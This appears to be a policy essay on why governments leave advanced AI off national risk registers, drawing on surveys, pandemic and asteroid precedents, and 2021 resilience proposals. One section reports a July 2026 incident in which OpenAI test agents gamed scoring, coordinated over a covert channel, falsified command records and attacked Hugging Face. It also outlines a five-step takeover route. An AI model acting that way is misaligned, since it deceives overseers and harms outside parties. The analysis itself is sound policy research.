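| Arrival of AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains | Median 2032; 80% expected it by 2035 |
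| Whether reliable warning signs would come before such AI | 39% confident, 39% sceptical, 5% very confident |

The respondents clearly distinguished loss of control from extinction. They thought AI had about a one in three chance of operating outside human control, which could include an incident that harms nobody, but most put the chance of extinction below one in a hundred.

The survey's best-known result is weaker than its foreword suggests. In it, a retired general and the think tank's chief executive write that a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. Only 56 people gave usable answers to both questions, and 61% of them, about 34 people, answered this way. That is less than a third of the sample. Only about 25 people clearly thought the risk was too high, because the rest of the 34 chose the same range for both answers.

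Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also warn that their sample may contain too many people who already consider AI important. Even so, the results count against the idea that security officials leave AI off simply because hardly any of them believe in the danger.

### Whether the danger is too speculative

The argument that AI is too speculative to list has two premises:

1. A government should plan only for dangers that it can describe and has evidence for.
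2. Nobody has such evidence for a catastrophe caused by advanced AI.

The White House came close to the first premise in 2026 when it rejected "speculative" scenarios in its resilience strategy. RAND researchers came close to the second when they found no compelling evidence for an AI takeover within 30 years. A 2023 *Nature* editorial made a related argument about public debate, urging people to stop talking about an AI "doomsday" and discuss the harm AI was already doing.

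Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, replied to the *Nature* editorial. Huw Price is a philosopher and a former academic director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency doctors, for example, investigate many chest pains that turn out to be harmless, because missing a heart attack is much worse than running an unnecessary test.

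Price estimates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and he suggests that rate as a very rough upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the whole species. It is unclear, though, whether AI should meet that standard per year or per new model, and the two could differ greatly.

One objection is that a low enough bar would admit any risk. Someone could invent a disaster so large that even a minute probability of it would require action, a problem philosophers call "Pascal's mugging". Price accepts this in general but replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from minute. That is true, but these estimates are opinions, and their size cannot make up for a lack of other evidence.

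Price makes a stronger case for having someone in government study the danger than for including it in any particular document. A government could satisfy him by funding a research institute well, even if it left AI out of its register.

The premise that there is no evidence has become much harder to defend. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, distinguishes AI risks that have already caused documented harm, such as scams and cyberattacks, from others that are more uncertain but could be severe. The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make such a weapon.

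Bengio and colleagues also report that safety tests have become less reliable. AI models more often distinguish a test from real use, and they exploit loopholes in the tests. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it used to be, and officials who wait for a test to demonstrate the danger may act too late.

The report includes a chapter on loss of control. The British government can hardly dismiss this research as fringe, because its AI Security Institute helps run the report's secretariat and its AI minister wrote one of the forewords.

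### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 a group of AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found.

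OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a string of data, called a flag, as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents with those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but these agents noticed that they all downloaded software from the same internal store and found that they could leave messages there.

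About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. Within hours, they worked out how to generate any flag without doing the task. They wrongly assumed that an automated scorer would read the records of their work and disqualify anyone who had cheated, so hundreds of them joined projects to deceive it, some even though they risked failing their own tasks. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

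The agents also experimented with falsifying their own records. In about 7% of the records the investigators evaluated, an agent had disguised one command as another, though only on a small scale.

The incident refutes the claim that loss of control exists only in thought experiments. Agents escaped the limits their developer had set, cooperated in large numbers and attacked an outside company. Many had recognised that the attack was not part of their assigned task.

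The incident still falls far short of being evidence of extinction risk. The agents were trying to get a passing score, and nothing in the investigators' account suggests that they wanted power over people or meant to hurt anyone. Their activity fell sharply once many of their runs ended on 12 July. They had no control over weapons, laboratories or power stations, and the incident does not show that they could have gained it.

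One of the investigators nevertheless regards it as a major warning. Cotra, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, compares it with the cases of cheating publicly known six months earlier, in which single agents typically altered a test or opened an answer file. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra says the incident feels "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. The feared route has several steps:

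1. Agents set up a hidden operation inside an AI company.
2. They draw newer and more capable models into it.
3. They weaken the company's security and monitoring.
4. They gain control of the company and of how it develops AI.
5. They seize power from governments and armed forces that have come to depend on the company's systems.

Even if each step had a 50% chance of following from the one before, all five would happen only about 3% of the time. Those odds are invented, but they show why progress on the early steps is weak evidence about the last. The July incident is relevant mostly to the first and third steps, and hardly at all to whether armies would hand over that much control. But a 3% chance would be very high for an event that could end human self-government.

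A commenter on Cotra's article suggested a simpler explanation, that the agents were just trying very hard to complete a task. This may be right, but it is only partly reassuring, because agents that hide evidence to pass a test might also hide it from people if that helped them with something else.

Choosing between these readings requires knowing why the agents behaved as they did. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks a full investigation should establish, including whether particular training had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. A tendency that grows as agents become more capable would be far more serious than a fault in one training run, which might be easy to correct.

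The existing investigation cannot settle this. The team relied heavily on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, to read the huge volume of records. It did not examine a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say the unexplained cuts contained nothing important to their conclusions. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* argued that companies should have to give outside investigators the kind of access that American transport accident investigators get.

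### Whether other entries already count AI

A second possible justification is that AI is a risk amplifier. It has these premises:

1. AI does its worst damage by making other dangers likelier or more severe.
2. Those other dangers are already on the list, with the effect of AI included.
3. Preparing for them is therefore enough.

British officials seem to hold this view, since they class AI as a chronic risk and monitor how it affects the emergencies in the register. Outside government, the Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) expresses something close to the first premise. After 18 months of meetings with experts, the organisation concluded that AI changes the speed, scale and interaction of existing dangers. But it draws the opposite conclusion about policy and wants governments to pay more attention to AI. The Future of Life Institute funded this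 project too, as the Federation's *Converging Risks* (2026) discloses.

The first premise has good support. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked respondents to name the three greatest threats from AI to American security, 72% included misuse by adversaries, more than any other threat. A panellist quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reported that 70% of those asked about biological weapons said AI already meaningfully increases the risk that someone will develop them. The panellist found less agreement among people who build biological AI models or work in laboratories, so the figure may partly reflect how security officials tend to think.

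Preparing for ordinary dangers also helps. The Cabinet Office reports that two pilot projects using advanced AI have helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government computer systems. Those repairs will keep out some attackers whether or not they use AI.

The premise that the existing entries include AI's effect is much weaker. The British likelihood bands are so wide that a cyberattack's score would stay the same if AI doubled its chance from 2% to 4%. If AI did the same to five such risks at once, the matrix would not change, even though the country could expect about twice as many of those emergencies.

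Listing risks separately also hides the causes they share. Suppose a new AI model makes cyberattacks and biological attacks easier in the same month. A planner who sees them as unrelated has little reason to prepare for both at once.

Some AI dangers do not fit under another entry. One is the gradual surrender of human decisions to AI, which is neither a cyberattack nor a biological attack. In the American survey, 39% of respondents put it among their top three threats. The July incident took the form of a cyberattack, so a company in Hugging Face's position could use its existing plans to repair the damage. But police and security services usually try to identify and deter the people behind an attack, and no person had ordered this one.

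The amplifier argument is a good reason not to add a single entry called "AI", which would count much of the same harm twice, but it does not justify leaving out a specific emergency that begins with AI agents acting on their own.

### Whether another document covers it

Officials can also argue that AI belongs in another document. This justifies leaving it out only if that document covers the danger and the people who would need to act can use it.

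This defence is fairly good for science and innovation strategies, because a general strategy does not need to describe loss of control over AI if a specialist institute is studying it with adequate money and staff. The defence is weaker for Britain's risk register. When an MP asked about loss of control, a minister referred to scenarios in a departmental register that hospitals and councils apparently cannot read.

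The Cabinet Office acknowledged the danger in its October press release, but did not give a hospital manager a likelihood, a damage estimate or a list of preparations. The *International AI Safety Report* is also public and far more detailed, but Bengio and colleagues deliberately make no policy recommendations, so it does not give officials any tasks either.

The defence also becomes circular if everyone uses it. A science strategy can leave AI to the AI strategy, which can leave emergencies to the risk register, which can leave AI to a specialist team. Each decision is reasonable by itself, but a danger can still end up with no public plan.

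### The department that promotes AI

Advanced AI may be left off partly because the officials responsible for its risks also promote its use. This explanation holds only if a department with both jobs would avoid publishing a scenario that could frighten investors or the public. Britain's science department had both jobs until July 2026, and Canada's AI safety institute is part of the department that promotes innovation.

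It is much harder to show that the conflict of interest kept AI off any list. No official has publicly said so, and the British department funded research on loss of control and wrote scenarios about it, which a purely self-interested promoter would avoid. The conflict may have affected what the department published more than what it studied.

The AI minister's statements fit either reading. In his foreword to the *International AI Safety Report*, written while he worked in that department, Narayan said that a shared understanding of AI would "build trust, enable adoption" and bring prosperity. In October he told AI companies not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. AI strategy had moved to the Cabinet Office by then, but the July incidents had also happened, and they alone could explain his firmer tone.

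Dependence on industry could have a similar effect. Respondents to the American survey complained that the government lacked technical staff and had no independent way to evaluate AI systems. An official who has to ask an AI company whether a disaster is plausible will find it hard to publish a scenario that the company rejects. This probably matters less in Britain, where the AI Security Institute can test models itself.

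### Nobody owns extinction

In the British risk register, the department that owns a risk normally leads the response to it. No department could respond to human extinction, because there would be no survivors. All the useful work would have to come beforehand, and a list of emergencies is a poor way to assign it.

Nathan and Hyams' interviews suggest why departments do not volunteer for such work. A senior epidemiologist said public health agencies struggle to get steady funding for emergencies, which people see as unpredictable and unusual. An international civil servant said colleagues had to respond to their member states, the 24-hour news cycle and rival agencies. Another interviewee compared lawmakers to "single parents with three jobs", with little time for anything but the next problem.

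Nathan and Hyams conclude that governments neglect some catastrophic risks almost by accident, because attention is limited and the subject is nobody's job. They think this neglect is easier to remedy than neglect caused by military or economic competition, since governments would not have to give up something they want.

The American survey suggests the problem persists. Respondents said that even if a warning of lost control appeared, there was no process for deciding how to respond. Asked about the most significant gaps in defences against AI threats, 59% chose speed of response and 48% chose legal and regulatory frameworks.

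The lack of a responsible body is a better explanation for leaving out human extinction than for leaving out smaller AI emergencies. In October, the British government found two bodies to plan for incidents involving AI agents, and it could have asked them earlier.

### Documents that age quickly

Officials may simply have been too slow, and the timing was unlucky. The agents began their attack on Hugging Face on 11 July 2026, and the British government published its new risk register, which warned about cyberattacks, on 14 July. OpenAI did not disclose the incident until 21 July, so the officials who wrote the register could not have used it.

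Specialists also have trouble keeping up. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Five months later, hundreds of agents were working together on projects that lasted days. A government's ten-year science strategy is far less likely to stay current.

But slowness cannot fully explain why advanced AI is left off. The British government had its loss-of-control scenarios at least four months before it published the register, and AI researchers had described the danger long before that. The main delay may be between knowing about a danger and acting on it, as Nathan and Hyams' interviewees described when they said governments wait for disasters.

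American policy followed the same pattern in 2026. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* notes that the Trump administration sought early access to advanced models only after a cybersecurity scare over reports that an Anthropic model could find and exploit software flaws at unprecedented speed. Learning from incidents works as long as people can recover from the first serious one.

### Distrust of the language

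Some officials may also avoid the subject because it sounds foolish. One of Nathan and Hyams' interviewees said that talk of global catastrophic risk "scares" senior leaders and strikes people who manage risks as "too far out", and thought "tail end risk mitigation" might be a better term to use with them. Another looked forward to telling a four-star general about work on existential risk without the general thinking of a "doomsday prepper".

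That may have become easier. A retired three-star general helped write the foreword to the 2026 survey, whose respondents were asked directly about human extinction. But the studies differed in their questions and in the kinds of people surveyed, so they cannot show how much opinion has changed. A minority of the 2026 respondents still rejected terms such as "superintelligence". Some said companies manipulate the definitions to create hype and attract investment.

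Officials' distrust of terms like "existential risk" explains why strategies omit the terms better than it explains why they omit the research. Officials who dislike the phrase can fund the same research under another name. The American government, for example, planned research on controlling AI without using the term "AI safety".

Nathan and Hyams also found that several interviewees moved quickly from possible threats to problems they could solve, a habit that may matter more for science strategies. One, who worked on British research policy, answered a follow-up question about future technology with lessons from the response to COVID-19. Officials who think this way do useful work, but they will tend to write strategies about things they already know how to do. They can leave out a danger that has no agreed remedy, even if everyone involved believes it is real.

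### The sceptics' best case

A sceptic can accept everything the investigators found in July and still oppose listing AI. On this view, OpenAI gave its agents a badly designed test, with some impossible tasks, and accidentally left them a way to communicate. The agents then pursued a passing score any way they could. The sceptic concludes that better tests and better isolation would fix the problem, and that the evidence does not support predictions of an AI takeover.

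Many AI researchers also have other priorities. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which a University College London team asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI. The team concluded that existential threat was not the researchers' main worry. A sceptic may ask why a civil servant should list extinction as a risk if the people closest to the technology worry more about other things.

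Another reason is that the probability is hard to estimate. Most of the American practitioners put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%, which could mean 0.9% or one in a billion. An official who chose a figure from that range would be giving the state's backing to a guess. Ministers might then rush into ineffective rules that are hard to remove, a danger of acting too early that Bengio and colleagues recognise. AI companies might even welcome the entry, because it would make their products seem immensely powerful.

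The researchers' priorities are the weakest part of this case for leaving advanced AI off. A researcher can worry most about disinformation and still think that AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The British register contains dozens of risks, so a risk does not have to be the greatest worry to be included.

The argument about numbers is much better. It is a good reason to leave human extinction out of a register for local planners and cover it in a separate assessment of extreme risks, where experts can explain their uncertainty at length.

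None of this counts against a narrower entry on AI agents that spread through other organisations' computers and resist removal. Officials could write one without predicting superintelligence, by starting from the records of July 2026 and asking what would have happened if the agents had broken into a hospital's supplier. They would have to estimate a likelihood from very few cases, but they already do that for other rare emergencies.

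The sceptics may also be right that better tests and isolation would prevent another such attack. That would lower the likelihood score but would not justify leaving the risk out. The British government still lists a nuclear accident in its register, although engineers know a great deal about how to prevent one.

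## Whether being listed brings research and preparation

People who argue about whether advanced AI belongs on a government risk list usually assume that listing determines whether a risk gets money and plans. That assumption can be checked against three risks. British officials ranked a pandemic first for about 15 years before COVID-19. The United States has a strategy and a budget for asteroid impacts, though they are extremely rare. Judging by the guide to the 2026 edition, Britain's public risk register has no separate entry for loss of control over AI, but a state institute studies it.

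### Fifteen years at the top

Pandemic influenza was the most serious emergency in Britain's risk assessments from 2005 until just before COVID-19. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, his first briefing put the chance of a flu pandemic at 3% in any year and the reasonable worst case at 750,000 deaths. Yet the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) concluded that the country was "ill prepared for dealing with a catastrophic emergency".

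The scenarios were partly at fault. In the 2019 assessment, one scenario imagined a flu pandemic that killed 820,000 people, and another imagined a different new disease that killed 200. The health department had based the second on SARS, a coronavirus that infected about 8,000 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003, with only one confirmed case in Britain. Neither scenario resembled COVID-19, a coronavirus disease that spread across the world as pandemic flu does. Officials assumed that plans for flu would work for other respiratory diseases. Hallett calls the gap in the scenarios a fundamental error, because SARS and a later coronavirus, MERS, had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable.

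The planners' aim was also too modest. The government's 2011 flu strategy assumed that nobody could stop a new virus from spreading, and it aimed to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks. Officials planned how to manage the dead, but nobody built a testing and contact tracing system that could handle more than a small outbreak. Hancock told the inquiry that planning to cope with the virus rather than stop it was a bigger mistake than preparing for the wrong virus.

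The high ranking did lead to activity. In October 2016 more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of a flu pandemic. It showed that Britain's plans and capabilities were "currently not sufficient" for a severe one. Ministers asked for a board to fix these shortcomings. By August 2017 the head of emergency planning was warning that the health department had not committed enough resources to the work, and the board did not meet from November 2018 to November 2019.

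Exercise Alice, held earlier in 2016, was closer to the Covid-19 pandemic because it rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, which is also caused by a coronavirus. Participants agreed 12 actions, including a briefing on South Korea, which had quarantined about 17,000 people during its 2015 MERS outbreak. The health department did not assign the actions to anyone, and it never produced the briefing.

South Korea used its experience of MERS to build a laboratory network that could expand testing quickly, and Taiwan made similar preparations after SARS. Both moved fast in January 2020. A frightening outbreak seems to have prompted more preparation than a high ranking on a risk register, though two countries are a small sample. Hallett thinks the mild swine flu pandemic of 2009 had the opposite effect in Britain because it gave governments there a false sense of security.

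Vaccine research went better. The relevant list there came from the World Health Organization (WHO), which in 2017 and 2018 named diseases that urgently needed research. It left out influenza, which already had vaccines, and included SARS and MERS. Oxford scientists were developing a MERS vaccine when COVID-19 appeared, and they quickly adapted its design. The WHO had looked for gaps in knowledge, while British emergency planners had focused on the most serious plausible event. A science strategy that identified such gaps might therefore do more for research than one that copied the top of a risk register.

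Hallett accepts expert evidence that nobody could reasonably have expected Britain to be fully prepared for an unknown disease on the scale of COVID-19. But the pandemic is likely to cost the government more than £376 billion, so even expensive preparations could have paid for themselves by shortening it a little.

### Asteroids and a measurable target

Planetary defence means finding asteroids and comets that could hit the Earth, and preventing or preparing for an impact. In the United States it grew out of numerical targets. In 1998 NASA, under pressure from Congress, set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across within ten years, and astronomers reached that target by about 2011. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of those at least 140 metres across by 2020. NASA missed that deadline, and by 2025 astronomers had found fewer than half of them.

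Funding followed slowly, with NASA spending about $4 million on the search in 2009, $40 million in 2014, and about $150 million on planetary defence as a whole in 2019. Much of the later increase paid for the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART), which cost about $325 million. On 26 September 2022, DART deliberately crashed into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres across that circles a larger one and posed no threat to the Earth. The crash shortened Dimorphos's orbit of 11 hours and 55 minutes by about 33 minutes, well above the 73 seconds NASA had set as the minimum for success.

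DART was the first demonstration that people can change the path of an object in space. Deflecting one on course to hit Earth would need years of warning, so finishing the search for such objects still matters.

The White House published its first full strategy for asteroid hazards in 2018 and revised it in April 2023. The revised version has six goals for the following ten years:

- find and track more of the objects
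- predict their paths and effects better
- develop ways to deflect or break them up
- cooperate with other countries
- rehearse the emergency response
- coordinate the federal agencies involved

By 2018 NASA had been searching for 20 years and was already designing DART, so the strategy cannot explain how the work began. The 2005 law is a better explanation because it gave a specific agency a numerical target and a deadline. But the budget stayed tiny for years, and roughly doubled only after February 2013, when a meteor exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, and injured about 1,500 people. The asteroid programme therefore seems to have needed an incident too, despite its apparent foresight.

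Listing a risk in a strategy does not protect the funding for work on it either. In March 2022, six months before DART reached its target, NASA proposed cutting funding for NEO Surveyor, a space telescope meant to find undiscovered 140-metre asteroids, and delaying its launch by at least two years to pay for other missions. Congress restored some of the funding. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting NASA's science budget for 2026 by almost half but kept the telescope, and in January 2026 Congress rejected most of the cuts. NASA plans to launch NEO Surveyor in late 2027 at the earliest.

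### Research on AI without a register entry

Risks can get research without being listed. In 2021 the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk cited Toby Ord's estimate that the whole world spent around $100 million on reducing existential risk. In 2023 Britain committed more than that, £100 million, to the forerunner of the AI Security Institute, without first putting loss of control over AI in its public risk register.

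The government did promise, in its National AI Strategy of September 2021, to take "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. The promise may have made it easier for officials to act later, but they didn't find large sums of money until 2023, after ChatGPT had made the technology familiar to ministers.

A register entry could still add things that a research institute does not supply, most obviously a risk owner. Loss of control still seemed to lack one in March 2026, when a minister answered an MP's question about it.

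An entry would also bring AI into the government's tests of its readiness. The Cabinet Office's July 2026 progress report, *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan*, describes an assessment of 23 national response capabilities against planning assumptions based on the reasonable worst-case scenarios. If one of those scenarios involved AI agents spreading through hospital suppliers' servers, officials might discover that nobody had the authority to disconnect the servers, a problem they could miss if no scenario tested for it.

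Exercises are another benefit of being listed. The government recently held Exercise Pegasus, its largest pandemic rehearsal so far, and plans a national exercise on home defence in 2027. The progress report does not announce an AI exercise, and it discusses AI in only one paragraph, about jobs, deepfakes and social trust.

Listing a danger would affect local planners less directly. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 already requires councils, emergency services and health bodies to assess the risk of emergencies and plan for them, whether or not a danger appears in the national register. A listing would give them a common scenario to work from and make the danger harder to overlook. The government is reviewing the Act and expects to report in March 2027.

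Pandemic preparation before 2020 is a reason to expect less from a listing. Pandemic risk had all these advantages, including an owner, national exercises and local plans. But only eight of 42 local resilience forums took part in Exercise Cygnus, and the association that represents councils did not learn of Exercise Alice until 2022. Nobody made the responsible department finish the work it had started.

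A badly chosen AI scenario could do harm. If officials described only a criminal using AI to attack a bank, planners might assume they had dealt with AI and ignore AI agents that act without anyone's orders, much as the flu scenario led them to neglect coronaviruses.

### What researchers proposed in 2021

Some researchers had already suggested ways to make departments finish the work. Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther (2021), in *Future Proof*, a report for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, proposed a system that they costed at £8.3 million a year. They borrowed its structure, known as "three lines of defence", from industry:

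1. Small teams in government departments would manage the extreme risks that fell to each department.
2. A Chief Risk Officer, with a central office, would check their plans and hold ministers to account for them.
3. An independent National Extreme Risks Institute would audit the government's work and identify risks that belonged to no minister.

The Future of Humanity Institute's *Extreme Risks Working Paper 2021-1* (2021) recommended eight departmental teams, with AI safety among their subjects. A House of Lords committee also called for a Chief Risk Officer, as Wired-Gov reported. The UK Government replied that it would consider the post as part of a wider reform.

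Ord and colleagues also made cheaper and more specific suggestions. They proposed spending £600,000 a year to track progress in AI, £800,000 on a permanent "red team" of experts to look for weaknesses in government plans, and about £35 million on free computing for researchers working on AI safety and socially useful projects.

In its consultation on a national resilience strategy, the government suggested that it might "not be practicable" to plan for statistically unlikely existential risks, and that academic centres would have an important role in monitoring them. In their September 2021 response, *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk*, Maas, Cooke and colleagues at Cambridge objected that some of these risks are not so unlikely. They cited highly uncertain models in which the chance of nuclear war could be as high as 1.17% a year. If that rate stayed constant, a child born today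 would have a roughly 60% chance of seeing one in their lifetime.

They also pointed out that American and European space agencies prepare for large asteroid strikes, which are far less likely, so a low probability does not by itself make planning impracticable. They asked the government to define catastrophic and existential risks clearly, say who was responsible for them, update its biosecurity strategy, and measure the progress and effects of AI. They were right to press the point about responsibility, because one of the two centres the government had expected to do the monitoring, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, closed in April 2024.

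| Proposal from 2021 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chief Risk Officer and central risk office | Not adopted; departments still own risks, and a Cabinet Office directorate leads the system |
| Independent institute for extreme risks | Not adopted; the Cabinet Office plans independent panels and ran a pilot in December 2025 |
| Permanent red team | Partly adopted; a red team challenged the 2026 assessment of national capabilities |
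| Better assessment of extreme risks | Under review; the Cabinet Office is considering several scenarios per risk, with changes from 2027 |
| Updated biosecurity strategy | Adopted in 2023 |
| Screening of all DNA orders for dangerous pathogens | Voluntary guidance in 2024 |
| Government tracking of AI progress | Adopted through the AI Security Institute |
| Free computing for AI safety research | Partly adopted; public supercomputers serve AI research in general |
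| No AI in nuclear command systems | Partly adopted; the government promised in 2022 to keep human control of nuclear weapons, without excluding AI |

These researchers probably do not deserve credit for every change. COVID-19 would have led to a new biosecurity strategy anyway, and ChatGPT had more to do with the AI institute than any think tank did. Still, the government was much readier to pay for research than to let someone overrule its departments. The five new Chief Resilience Officers work in local areas such as Cumbria and Suffolk, so they do not fill the post that Ord and colleagues wanted, although the title sounds similar.

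The UK Covid-19 Inquiry met the same resistance. Its *Inquiry Recommendations* include abolishing the lead-department model for emergencies that affect the whole country, and having the Cabinet Office monitor other departments' preparations. The Cabinet Office has strengthened its own leadership role in such emergencies but kept the model, because it wants the people with the most relevant expertise to lead the response. That is sensible for an outbreak of foot and mouth disease, but harder to apply if AI agents disable hospitals, banks and water companies on the same day, because several departments would each have part of the expertise.
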